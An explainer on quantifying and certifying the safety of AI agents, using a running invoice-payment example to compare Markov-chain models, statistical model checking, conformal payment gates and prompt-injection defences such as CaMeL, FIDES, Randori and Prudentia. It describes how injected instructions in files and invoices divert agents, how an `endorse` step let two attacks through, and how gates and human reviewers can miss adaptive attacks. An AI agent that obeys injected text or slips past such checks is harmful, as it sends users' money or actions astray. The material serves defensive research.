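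Suppose the directory search returns both Hartleys in 1 run in 100. In those runs the agent pays the wrong one 10% of the time, and in all other runs it never does. The overall rate is 0.1%, as in the fitted chain. But the chain assigns 0.1% to every working step, when the true chance is either 10% or zero. A monitor that used the chain's estimates to stop any run with more than a 1% chance of harm would never intervene. The chain also mispredicts the effect of changes. If the company sent every invoice with two matching suppliers to a person, wrong payments would stop, but the chain would still predict 0.1% for the remaining runs.

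More data wouldn't help, because the chain has already learned the correct average. *ProbGuard* states that its learning bounds do not cover the case where the abstraction is inadequate.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tries to test the assumption before anyone relies on it. Its method, TraceToChain, describes each step of a trace by features such as the tool used and whether the step is a retry, groups similar steps into states automatically, and fits a chain that ends in success or failure. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between the intermediate states, and R the list of probabilities of succeeding directly from each of them. The probability of eventual success is the starting state's entry in

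(I − Q)⁻¹R.

The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of visits to each state. The same formula gives the chance of harm if R lists each state's chance of leading directly to harm. For the invoice agent, Q is 0.8, so the agent works for 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average. Each step has a 0.0002 chance of leading to a wrong payment, so the total chance is 5 × 0.0002, again 0.1%.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first fits a second chain whose next state depends on the last two states, then uses the Akaike information criterion to check whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. The second uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success. If the chain fails either test, the method calls for new states or a richer model.

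The two tests catch different errors. Both accepted all 30 simulated datasets that came from a true Markov chain. On 15 datasets in which the next state depended on the last two states, the memory test rejected all 15 and the timing test rejected none.

Neither test would detect the two Hartleys, though. The previous state is "working" in both kinds of run, so a chain with a longer memory fits no better. If both kinds take about as long to finish, the success times also match.

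The evidence for TraceToChain comes from simulations. In the main test, it learned from 200 runs for each of seven agent frameworks and predicted another 200. The predicted and observed success curves differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. But a true Markov chain generated those runs, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* says this does not prove that real agents are Markov, and it leaves raw traces from benchmarks such as SWE-bench for future work. An error of 5 points would also be far too large for a target of 0.1%.

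One of the paper's smaller results is more useful for the Hartley problem. If repeated trials share a hidden condition, they all succeed or all fail more often than independent trials would. Suppose the company runs each invoice twice. If every run has a 0.1% chance of a wrong payment, both runs go wrong for 1 invoice in a million. If instead 1% of invoices have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1%, but both runs go wrong for 1 invoice in 10,000. A hundredfold excess of double failures would reveal the hidden condition, although the company would need to run tens of thousands of invoices to see any double failures.

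### Putting the history back

The simplest remedy is to add the relevant piece of history to the state. *ProbGuard* does this for rules with deadlines, such as a traffic rule that a car must start moving within 100 control cycles after the light turns green. It pairs the chain with a countdown, so each state also records how many cycles remain, and breaking the rule means reaching the state where the countdown has expired. The invoice company could similarly split "working" according to whether the search returned one Hartley or two. But each added yes-or-no question can double the number of states, and every new state needs its own counts.

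Someone also has to know which question to add. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help with this by guiding the abstraction of agent traces, then learns a stochastic automaton (a state machine with probabilities) from the abstracted traces. The language model could find distinctions that an expert would miss, but the labels then depend on it, so a tester has to check that it labels similar steps consistently.

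Intervals can also help. The upper end of 0.2% in the worked example holds even if the chance of a bad proposal changes from step to step and depends on everything the model has read, as long as it never exceeds 0.004 and the other two numbers stay fixed. It is hard to show that the chance stays within this limit. In the runs with two Hartleys, a 10% chance of harm per run means about 0.022 per step, more than five times the limit. An interval computed from pooled counts covers the average over histories, so it is weak evidence about the worst one. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses models with uncertain probabilities in monitors, where the distinction between average and worst-case histories also matters.

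A team can also build an agent that keeps no history. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) studies models that are prompted at every step with only the task and the current state. In one task, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes, the model names a direction and the agent moves that way only a third of the time. The paper's tool queries the model for an action in each state it reaches, follows only the states that this action can lead to, and passes the finished chain to Storm. The Markov property holds by design for this agent, and the resulting probabilities are exact.

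The method needs a complete model of the environment and a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The tool gets consistent answers by fixing random seeds, but a company that rents a model from a busy server can't rely on them, because outputs vary so much even at temperature 0. The open models in these tests also generally did worse than policies from ordinary reinforcement learning. An invoice agent without memory would need a prompt that included everything relevant from earlier steps, such as the directory listing two Hartleys.

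The opposite remedy is to keep the whole text so far as the state, so that the model's next-token probabilities are the transition probabilities. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds such a chain. To limit the number of states, it follows only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a maximum number k or until those tokens cover a share α of the probability. All other tokens lead to a terminal state.

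The number of states grows quickly. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain for five tokens of text had 94 states for Gemma-7B, which put most of its probability on a few next tokens, and about 255,000 for Mistral-7B. Building and checking the Mistral chain took over 13 hours and gave a 3.65% probability that the continuation of "The player won because" would use more male than female terms.

That probability is exact for the cut-down process but only a lower bound for the real model, as with the output-tree search described earlier. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the other 67% ends in terminal states. Cutting fewer tokens can be feasible for very short outputs. In a two-token test with Gemma-2B, following up to 32,000 tokens instead of 9 raised the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the measured probability from 0.4% to 0.5%.

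The objection largely does not apply to the worst-case setting. In a decision process with free choices, the checker covers every choice, so the model's choices can depend on its history in any way. The abstract states only have to include every move that the real system can make.

### Simulating and counting

Statistical model checking avoids building the chain at all. The tester runs the agent many times, checks on each trace whether the property held, and reports the share of traces where it did. The property can be any statement that a program can decide from a finite trace, such as "the agent never pays before it searches the directory". For independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough to put the estimate within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ:

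n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Margin of error ε | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 185 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 |

The 185 in the first row matches the smallest requirement that *ProbGuard* reports. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so the agent can have any number of them. The method also needs no Markov assumption, because it uses complete runs and never merges their histories.

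Like the simple confidence sequence described earlier, the formula requires many more runs than necessary when harms are rare. A tester who only wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 should use the exact binomial bound, which needs 2,995 clean runs instead of 1.8 million. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends confidence sequences to decision processes, which include free choices.

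Statistical model checking can be slow with a language model even when it needs few simulations. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies it to a simulation of many simple agents, with and without a language model controlling one of them, to estimate the share of "happy" agents at each of 60 steps. Both versions needed only 20 simulations for 95% intervals no wider than 0.1, but the simulations took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, with it.

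Twenty runs were enough because the share of happy agents barely varied between simulations. After twenty invoice runs without a wrong payment, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 14%.

Simulation also requires the tester to fix the free choices, because a simulator can't run "a model that may do anything". The tester has to pick particular policies and search among them for a bad one. Running the real invoice agent samples only its own policy. A policy that names Hartley Services every time is easy to find in a decision process with four actions, but running a model that almost never names it would not reveal that policy, however many runs the tester did.

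## What does conformal calibration guarantee about an agent's actions?

Conformal calibration changes which of the invoice agent's payments reach the bank, rather than just counting the wrong ones. The company adds a gate that blocks payments with a high risk score, and uses labelled past payments to decide how strict the gate has to be. The method extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

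The risk score can be any number the scaffold can compute before it pays, such as one minus the model's probability for the payee it named. A poor score makes the gate block more good payments, but the bound still holds.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the gate allows a payment when its score is at most τ. The company chooses τ in three steps:

1. It collects n past payment requests, and a person labels each one right or wrong.
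2. For each possible τ, it counts the wrong payments that the gate would have allowed, k(τ).
3. It picks the largest τ for which (k(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target error rate. If no τ qualifies, the gate blocks everything.

Write τ̂ for the chosen threshold, and let L(τ) be 1 if the next request is wrong and a gate at τ allows it, and 0 otherwise. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Risk Control*,

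E[L(τ̂)] ≤ α.

The same rule works for any bounded loss that never decreases as the gate loosens. If the loss on each case is at most B, the condition in step 3 becomes (total loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α. For the invoice agent, the loss could be the amount sent to the wrong supplier, at most £100 per payment. With 999 calibration cases and no losses at the chosen threshold, the expected loss on the next payment is at most £100/1,000, or ten pence.

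The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases doesn't change their joint probability. If the company could see the next case in advance, it could find τ′, the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Shuffling the cases leaves τ′ unchanged, and the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at τ′ is at most α. Because the company can't see the next case, the real rule counts it as an error, which is where the "+ 1" comes from. The rule therefore never picks a looser threshold than τ′. A stricter gate can't raise the loss, so the expected loss under the real rule is also at most α.

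That last step can fail if the agent tries again after a refusal. Suppose a strict gate blocks the correct payment to Hartley Supplies, and the agent then requests a payment to Hartley Services, which gets a lower score and goes through. A looser gate would have allowed the correct payment. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the rule can then miss its target by almost any amount. They fix this by assigning each case its worst loss at the given threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. Monotone losses make the chosen threshold stable, meaning it does about as well as one chosen with the new case included. Stability then gives the bound, so a designer could establish stability in some other way. For the invoice agent, it is simpler to hand the run to a person at the first refusal.

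### Why 999 cases are enough

If the gate allows no errors in the calibration set, a target of 1 in 1,000 requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, where n is the number of calibration cases. The set must therefore contain at least 999 cases. With fewer, the gate would block everything.

The gate's threshold sits just below the lowest-scoring wrong payment in the calibration set, so the next payment does harm only if it is wrong and scores even lower. At most one of the 1,000 cases, including the next payment, can be the lowest-scoring wrong payment, and each case is equally likely to be the newest. The chance of harm is therefore at most 1 in 1,000.

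A test with no failures needed 2,995 runs to put a 95% upper bound at the same rate. The conformal rule needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. Some calibration sets therefore give a gate that is too strict and others one that is too loose, and only the average across calibration sets has to meet the target.

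Suppose a weaker invoice agent would get 1 payment in 100 wrong without a gate. If its scores have no ties, the results for a target of 1 in 1,000 are:

| Calibration cases | Wrong payments the rule tolerates | Chance that the gate's true error rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 | Rate that 95% of gates stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | 37% | 0.30% |
| 2,999 | 2 | 42% | 0.21% |
| 9,999 | 9 | 46% | 0.16% |
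| 99,999 | 99 | 49% | 0.12% |

The 37% is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, the chance that the calibration set misses a group of low-scoring wrong payments that makes up 0.1% of all requests. With more data, the chance of exceeding the target approaches one half, but the excess becomes small. If 1,000 companies each calibrated a gate on 999 cases, about 370 of the gates would exceed the target. An insurer covering all the companies could rely on the average, but a single company can't tell whether its own gate meets the target. For 95% confidence that it does, the company can replace (k + 1)/(n + 1) with the Clopper-Pearson bound, which raises the minimum number of calibration cases to 2,995.

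The bound's denominator also includes blocked requests. If the gate blocks 90% of requests, one harmful payment per 1,000 requests amounts to one per 100 payments made.

### Averages that hide a rare group

An average over all payments can also hide a group in which the gate fails often. If suppliers with near-identical names send 1% of the invoices, a gate that meets a target of 1 in 1,000 could still let the agent pay the wrong supplier on one in ten of those invoices. The company can calibrate a separate threshold for that group, but it needs 999 cases to do so, which would take about 500 days to collect at 200 invoices a day in total.

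Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study this problem inside a single tool call in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. They give each argument a role, such as target (where an action goes), credential, command or content. Untrusted text may shape the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. An argument counts as violated when untrusted text changes it against the user's intent. If a fraction p of all arguments have a given role, a bound of α on the violation rate across all arguments guarantees only a bound of α/p for that role. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their tests, so a 1% bound on the overall rate could permit violations in about 8% of targets.

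On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, a single threshold with a 10% violation budget kept overall violations to 2.9% but let every attacked target through.

Rahman and colleagues instead run the conformal rule once per role, with a separate threshold and budget for each. A role with n calibration cases can't have a budget below 1/(n + 1). The calibration sets had 145 to 531 targets per model, which is enough for a 1% budget but not for 1 in 1,000. The sets had at most 22 credentials, so the method pools credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee does not apply to credentials alone. If credentials were 5% of the pool, a 1% budget would allow violations in up to 20% of them.

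The tests replayed recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Each argument's risk score was its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. When the gate flagged an argument, it could reject the call or restore a trusted value.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting calls | Tasks completed, restoring values | Harmless arguments changed or blocked |
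|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One calibrated threshold for all arguments | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold per argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Calibrated threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The gate makes the agents much safer, but rejecting calls also greatly reduces task completion. The completion figures are estimates, because nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a rejected call.

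Most of the robustness came from separating the roles rather than from the conformal rule. Rahman and colleagues froze the thresholds and tested them on eight new combinations of models and attacks, with a target budget of 2%. The calibrated per-role thresholds and ordinary fixed per-role thresholds both stayed within the budget in all eight. After recalibration on new data, the conformal rule did better, meeting the budget in 97.5% of conditions, compared with 89.4% for fixed thresholds.

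This score would work badly for the invoice agent. The right payee's name comes from the invoice, which is untrusted text, so a correct payment to Hartley Supplies would score as risky. A mistaken payment to Hartley Services would match the invoice less closely and score as safer. Calibration would still keep the bound valid, but it would have to block nearly every payment to do so.

### Users, tools and attackers

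Separate thresholds are practical for tools, because the scaffold can identify the tool in each call and collect cases for each one. They are harder for users, because a new user has no calibration cases. The gate has to treat new users like the average user or block everything they request until they have a history. If the company wants 95% confidence that ten groups all meet a target of 1 in 1,000, each group needs 5,296 cases with no error at the chosen threshold, the same number as in the test that allowed ten attempts.

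How well the guarantee protects against attackers depends on which cases the violation rate averages over. Rahman and colleagues average a role's violation rate over all arguments, attacked or not, so it equals the share of arguments that someone attacks times the success rate of those attacks. In their benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of targets were under attack, so the violation rate for targets is similar to the attack success rate. If someone attacked only 1 invoice in 100, a gate could allow every attack and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked cases, whose bound doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It still covers only attacks like those in the calibration set.

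Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for a fixed set of changes that an attacker might make. The company could list 50 ways of hiding instructions in an invoice, run each calibration invoice with each of them, and count the invoice as an error if any of them gets a wrong payment through. The average bound then covers an attacker who picks the best of the 50 for each invoice, but not one who uses a method that isn't on the list.

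### How many tries before an unsafe output

A rule whose guarantee holds on average across prompts can still give each prompt its own bound. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They define T as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response to the Hartley invoice names the wrong payee with probability 0.004, there is a 90% chance that T is at least 27. They aim to predict such a lower bound for a new prompt from its text alone.

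A tester who stops after ten safe responses knows only that T is more than ten. Statisticians call such data censored, and medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while patients are still alive. Davidov and colleagues handle it in four steps:

1. They train a model on one set of prompts to predict the quantiles of T.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, they choose how many responses to sample, using random draws whose probabilities depend only on the prompt.
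3. For each candidate bound, they count the calibration prompts that gave an unsafe response before the bound, among those with enough samples to check it. They weight each prompt by one over its chance of getting enough samples. If that chance was one in five, a miss counts five times.
4. They keep the highest quantile level at which the estimated share of misses is at most α, and at which every lower level also passed.

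The tester must not change the number of samples after seeing responses, since that would bias the weights. After calibration, predicting the bound for a new prompt takes one call to the prediction model and no further sampling.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, so it does not average over calibration sets. In return, the coverage falls short of 1 − α by a margin of at least

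√(7 ln(1/δ)/n)

for n calibration prompts, and by more if the weights are large. At δ = 5% and n = 1,000, a nominal 90% becomes a guaranteed 75.5%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 210,000 prompts. In experiments with Llama 3.2 on a collection of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Davidov and colleagues report more informative bounds than the alternatives they tried, so the method may do better in practice than this worst-case margin suggests.

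The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, but the responses to a single prompt can depend on each other in any way. This suits agents, which often retry with their earlier failures still in context. The company could use the bound to limit how many times the agent retries one invoice. But the coverage is an average over invoices, so all the misses could fall on invoices from suppliers with lookalike names.

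### Certificates about something other than the action

The bound applies to the quantity measured during calibration, which may not be the harm itself. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's text as the model writes it. A second model, the guardrail, rates the risk of each completed claim. If the risk is too high, the system returns to the end of the previous claim and generates a replacement.

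Kang and colleagues then compute an upper bound on the risk from a calibration set. If the average risk in that set is zero, their formula gives the same bound as a test with no failures. AdvBench, one of their two test suites, is therefore far too small to certify a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and they certified a risk of 10% instead. With Llama-3.1 models and attack text added to the prompts, the measured risk stayed below 10% in every certified configuration.

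Kang and colleagues measure risk as one minus the probability the guardrail assigns to a text being safe, so the guardrail both filters the text and scores the result. A guardrail that confuses the two Hartleys would pass the wrong payment and rate it safe, and the certified risk would be close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of this classifier, and that new kinds of query or attack may compromise it.

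Two of their theorems also need correcting. The first states that each output's risk stays below the bound with high probability, but the inequalities in its proof concern the average risk. If 5% of outputs had a risk of 1 and the rest had none, the bound could settle near 0.05, and that 5% of outputs would exceed it.

Another theorem states that the system's outputs follow the original model's distribution, restricted to safe outputs. Suppose a reply is equally likely to open with claim A or claim B, both safe, and the next claim is always safe after A but safe only one time in ten after B. About 91% of the original model's safe replies open with A. But the system regenerates only the flagged claim, so half of its replies open with A, which contradicts the theorem. The mismatch doesn't affect the risk bound, which comes from measured outputs.

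*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025), a system for self-driving cars, uses conformal prediction to produce a set of candidate paths that contains at least one safe path with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the calibration data contain only safe paths. Doula and colleagues claim the same probability for the single path that the car takes, but a set with a safe path can also include an unsafe one. The invoice agent has the same problem, because the set {Hartley Supplies, Hartley Services} contains the right payee but the agent still has to choose which one to pay. The company could have a person choose the payee whenever the set contains more than one name.

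### Data that shift or arrive in order

When new cases differ from the calibration cases, several variants keep some form of guarantee:

| Variant | What it needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted calibration | How much more common each kind of case has become | The same average bound for the new mix |
| Drift bound | A limit on the size of the change | An average error of at most α plus the change |
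| Calibration on a safe older agent | A trusted agent and its data | A limit on expected loss while the new agent departs from the old one |
| Online adjustment | A label soon after each run | A share of errors near α over a long stream, with no bound for any one run |
| Anytime-valid calibration | A label soon after each run | A bound on errors among the actions taken, valid at every moment with a stated probability |

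Weighted calibration counts each case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a separate threshold for each new input, and the threshold gets stricter as the input's weight grows. If an invoice's kind has become twice as common, the minimum of 999 cases rises to about 1,998, assuming the calibration weights average 1. If its kind was almost absent from the calibration set, the gate blocks the invoice, which is usually the right response.

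Angelopoulos and colleagues account for an unknown shift by adding to the bound the total-variation distance between the new case and each calibration case. With 999 calibration cases and a distance of 1 in 10,000 for each, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. This sum allows each calibration case to come from a different distribution. If the calibration cases are independent draws from a single distribution, Rahman and colleagues show that adding one distance is enough, which gives a bound of 0.11%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops risk control further for non-exchangeable data.

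Changing the agent is a special kind of distribution shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration data from a safe older policy to decide how aggressively a new policy may act. The invoice company could use its old agent this way if it already had good evidence that the old agent was safe.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses online adjustment for an agent that learns when to pass a question from a cheap model to an expensive one. For a payment gate, such a rule would tighten the threshold after each wrong payment and loosen it slightly after every other run. At a target of 1 in 1,000, one wrong payment would cancel the loosening from 999 good runs. If the runs are independent draws from one distribution and the agent's behavior stabilizes, the error rate converges to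 the target. If an adversary chooses the runs, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, which can miss the target by an amount that shrinks like T^(−0.4) over T runs at the paper's setting. For the 73,000 invoices in a year, that amount is about 1.1% before any constant factor, eleven times the target. A guarantee on the average also permits a gate that blocks everything in 999 runs and allows everything in the next.

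In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee for a model that keeps learning while in use. They track a running measure of evidence for each possible threshold, much like the ratio R in Wald's test, and act on the loosest threshold that the evidence supports. The guarantee holds simultaneously at all times, and it limits the error rate among the actions taken rather than among all requests. It is the most useful of these guarantees for a payment agent, but it requires the company to learn quickly which payments were wrong.

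### Is the guarantee free of distributional assumptions?

Researchers often call conformal methods distribution-free because the guarantee holds for any distribution of invoices, however bad the model and risk score are. But the guarantee still requires exchangeability, which is an assumption about the invoices' joint distribution, and agents often violate it.

The steps of a single run are not exchangeable, because the model's third request depends on the replies to the first two, and shuffling them would give a run that could never happen. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a gate that decides at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. The paper acknowledges that it neither checks nor relies on exchangeability across steps.

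Even when every step has a valid guarantee, errors can add up over a run. Li (2026) explains in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that if each of K steps has an error rate of α, the run's error rate can be as high as Kα. An invoice run with ten gated calls would need an error target of 1 in 10,000 per call to guarantee 1 in 1,000 per run, which takes 9,999 calibration cases for each call.

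Calibrating on whole runs is better. The company records complete runs without the gate, and counts a run as an error at threshold τ if a wrong payment occurs before the first request that scores above τ. If the real gate hands the run to a person at that request, raising τ can only let the run go further, so it never lowers the loss. The steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, and 999 recorded runs are enough for an average bound of 1 in 1,000 per run. The runs themselves still have to be exchangeable, so a shared memory between them would break the guarantee.

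A shift between datasets can break the guarantee completely. Li calibrated models that classify network traffic on one dataset and used them on another. In all 12 combinations, none of the prediction sets contained the true label, even though the models' best guesses were right up to 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator would have noticed the failure without any labels. A gate that refused whenever the set was empty would have been safe but useless, because it would have blocked nearly everything.

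An attacker is unlikely to cause such a visible failure. Anyone who can probe the gate will look for wrong payments with low scores, and the bound doesn't apply to cases chosen that way. Rahman and colleagues tested a mild form of this by removing the attacker's exact text from what the agent could read, so that the score could no longer match it. The score then ranked attacked targets worse than chance. A single threshold set on the original attacks allowed violations in 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating each role on labelled examples of the new attack cut violations to 0.04%, but the gate then changed or blocked 84% of harmless arguments.

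## How do proved and measured defences compare on the same agents?

Several research groups have run both proved and measured defences on AgentDojo. Its banking tasks resemble the invoice agent's work, since the agent reads files and past transactions and can send money.

### Randori on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each under nine attacks. They ran every combination three times with each of three models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5), for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, both with and without its policy checks.

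In both agents, a model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside text. A separate model without tools reads untrusted text when the program needs something from it. Randori's tools also check labels, so the tool that sends money rejects untrusted arguments.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
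| Randori | 75% | 65% | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Not reported | 54% | 0 of 864 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% | 38% | 0 of 588 |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. CaMeL's totals are smaller partly because some runs did not finish.

Turning on CaMeL's checks nearly halved its completion rate with both models. Randori, with its checks on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks off. But with only 16 tasks, each rate has a 95% interval of roughly ±20 points, so Randori could be noticeably better or worse than unchecked CaMeL. With MiMo-v2.5, `endorse` accounts for about 10 points of the 27-point gap between Randori and checked CaMeL.

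### Two attacks that the theorem allows

In the two successful attacks on Randori, described earlier, the attacker replaced a file of payment instructions. Both involved the same task, the same attack and the same model, GPT-5.2, which wrote a program to read the file, pass the payment details through `endorse` and send the money. The file tool labelled the attacker's text untrusted, but `endorse` relabelled the payment details as trusted, so the payment tool accepted them.

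Every check worked as specified, because the theorem's guarantee about untrusted data does not cover programs that use `endorse`. The attacker also did not need to take over the agent, because the program carried out the user's request using a false file.

Removing `endorse` blocks the attack but also makes three of the 16 tasks impossible, because they require the agent to act on what a file says. All of the invoice agent's work requires this.

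Two successes in 1,296 runs give a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 0.5%. This bound applies only to these nine attacks, on these tasks and models in these proportions. It also assumes that the runs are independent, which they were not, since the successful attack worked in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2. Counting each of the 144 task-attack combinations as one trial, with one failure, gives a bound of 3.3%. Neither bound is much use to someone who mostly asks GPT-5.2 to pay what a file says, because the observed success rate for that attack was two in three.

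Easy attacks also lower the overall failure rate. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that the user's task never calls, so a program written in advance would normally resist it without any label checks. Garby and colleagues therefore report the other 47 combinations separately. In those, 2 of 423 runs went wrong, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, or 9.7% if each combination is counted once instead of each run.

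Two attacks on unchecked CaMeL succeeded even in the easy group. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, so the file could choose which tool ran. Writing the program in advance protects the agent only if the program is restrictive enough.

### FIDES with its checks on and off

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. They used GPT-4o and an attack that exploits knowledge of the agent's tools, and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested Tool Filter, a probabilistic defence in which the model picks the tools it needs before it starts.

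| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 82% |
| Tool Filter | 20 | Not compared |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 61% |
| No defence except label checks | 0 | 41% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 52% |

The completion rates are averages over the 97 tasks, calculated from the rates for each environment. With its checks off, FIDES was no safer than Tool Filter. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model can open that text, and without the checks nothing then prevents it from following an attacker's instructions. With the checks on, no attack succeeded.

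The zeros depend on a manual review. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues found that the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked the tool call, or counted actions that the policy allowed.

Hiding text and running checks both reduce the number of tasks FIDES completes. Hiding text lowered completion by 21 points, partly because GPT-4o often handled the hidden values badly. This loss should shrink as models improve. With the checks on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. The checks lowered completion by another 9 points, mostly where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. This is true of 43% of the Slack tasks and 5% of the office tasks, and the loss from the checks was 16.2 points for Slack and 4.5 for office work.

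An agent can also pass a benchmark task without seeing the most relevant information. One task asks the agent to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines, so the model saw only details such as amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy and counted as a success on the benchmark.

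### Do deterministic defences complete fewer tasks?

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that agents complete fewer tasks with deterministic defences than with probabilistic ones. They cite the FIDES and CaMeL papers for a reduction of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but ran no probabilistic defences themselves. The table above shows a drop of the same size for FIDES, from 82% to 52%, but relative to an undefended agent. The evidence is therefore stronger that deterministic defences reduce task completion than that they reduce it more than a good probabilistic defence would.

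Kolluri and colleagues also argue that such comparisons are unfair. The figure for a deterministic agent counts only tasks that it finishes without human help. The figure for an undefended agent lets it take any action, which in a careful deployment would mean asking a person to approve the risky ones. They propose measuring the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals per task. With o3-mini and no approvals (k = 0), the results were:

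| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37.

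A deterministic defence can help an agent complete more tasks under attack. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also completed more tasks than the undefended agent in seven of eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth. The undefended agent was confused by hidden instructions that Prudentia never saw. But the only user tasks were upvoting a post and commenting on one, neither of which requires reading untrusted text.

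The invoice agent would fare much worse, because every payee comes from an invoice. Under Prudentia's policy for consequential actions, a person would have to approve each payment or vouch for each invoice, about 200 times a day. Vouching saves effort when one document leads to many actions, such as an email that lists ten jobs, but an invoice usually leads to one payment.

The security of these agents also depends on the person who approves their actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer would stop every malicious action, but warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking. If a reviewer missed 5% of malicious requests, only measurement would reveal it.

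A more serious problem with probabilistic defences is that attackers can adapt to them. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study that bypassed a combination of two such defences with a 100% success rate, and 12 others with similar ease. The 20 successful attacks on Tool Filter came from a fixed attack, so an attacker who adapts might do much better.

### Warning the model or withholding the answer

Enforcement can also matter when there is no attacker. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied tools that fail without reporting an error. For example, a database's API (the interface through which programs query it) may ignore a misspelled filter and return a plausible count that is too high. In 11 of 15 public research APIs, at least one of the mistakes they tried caused a silent failure.

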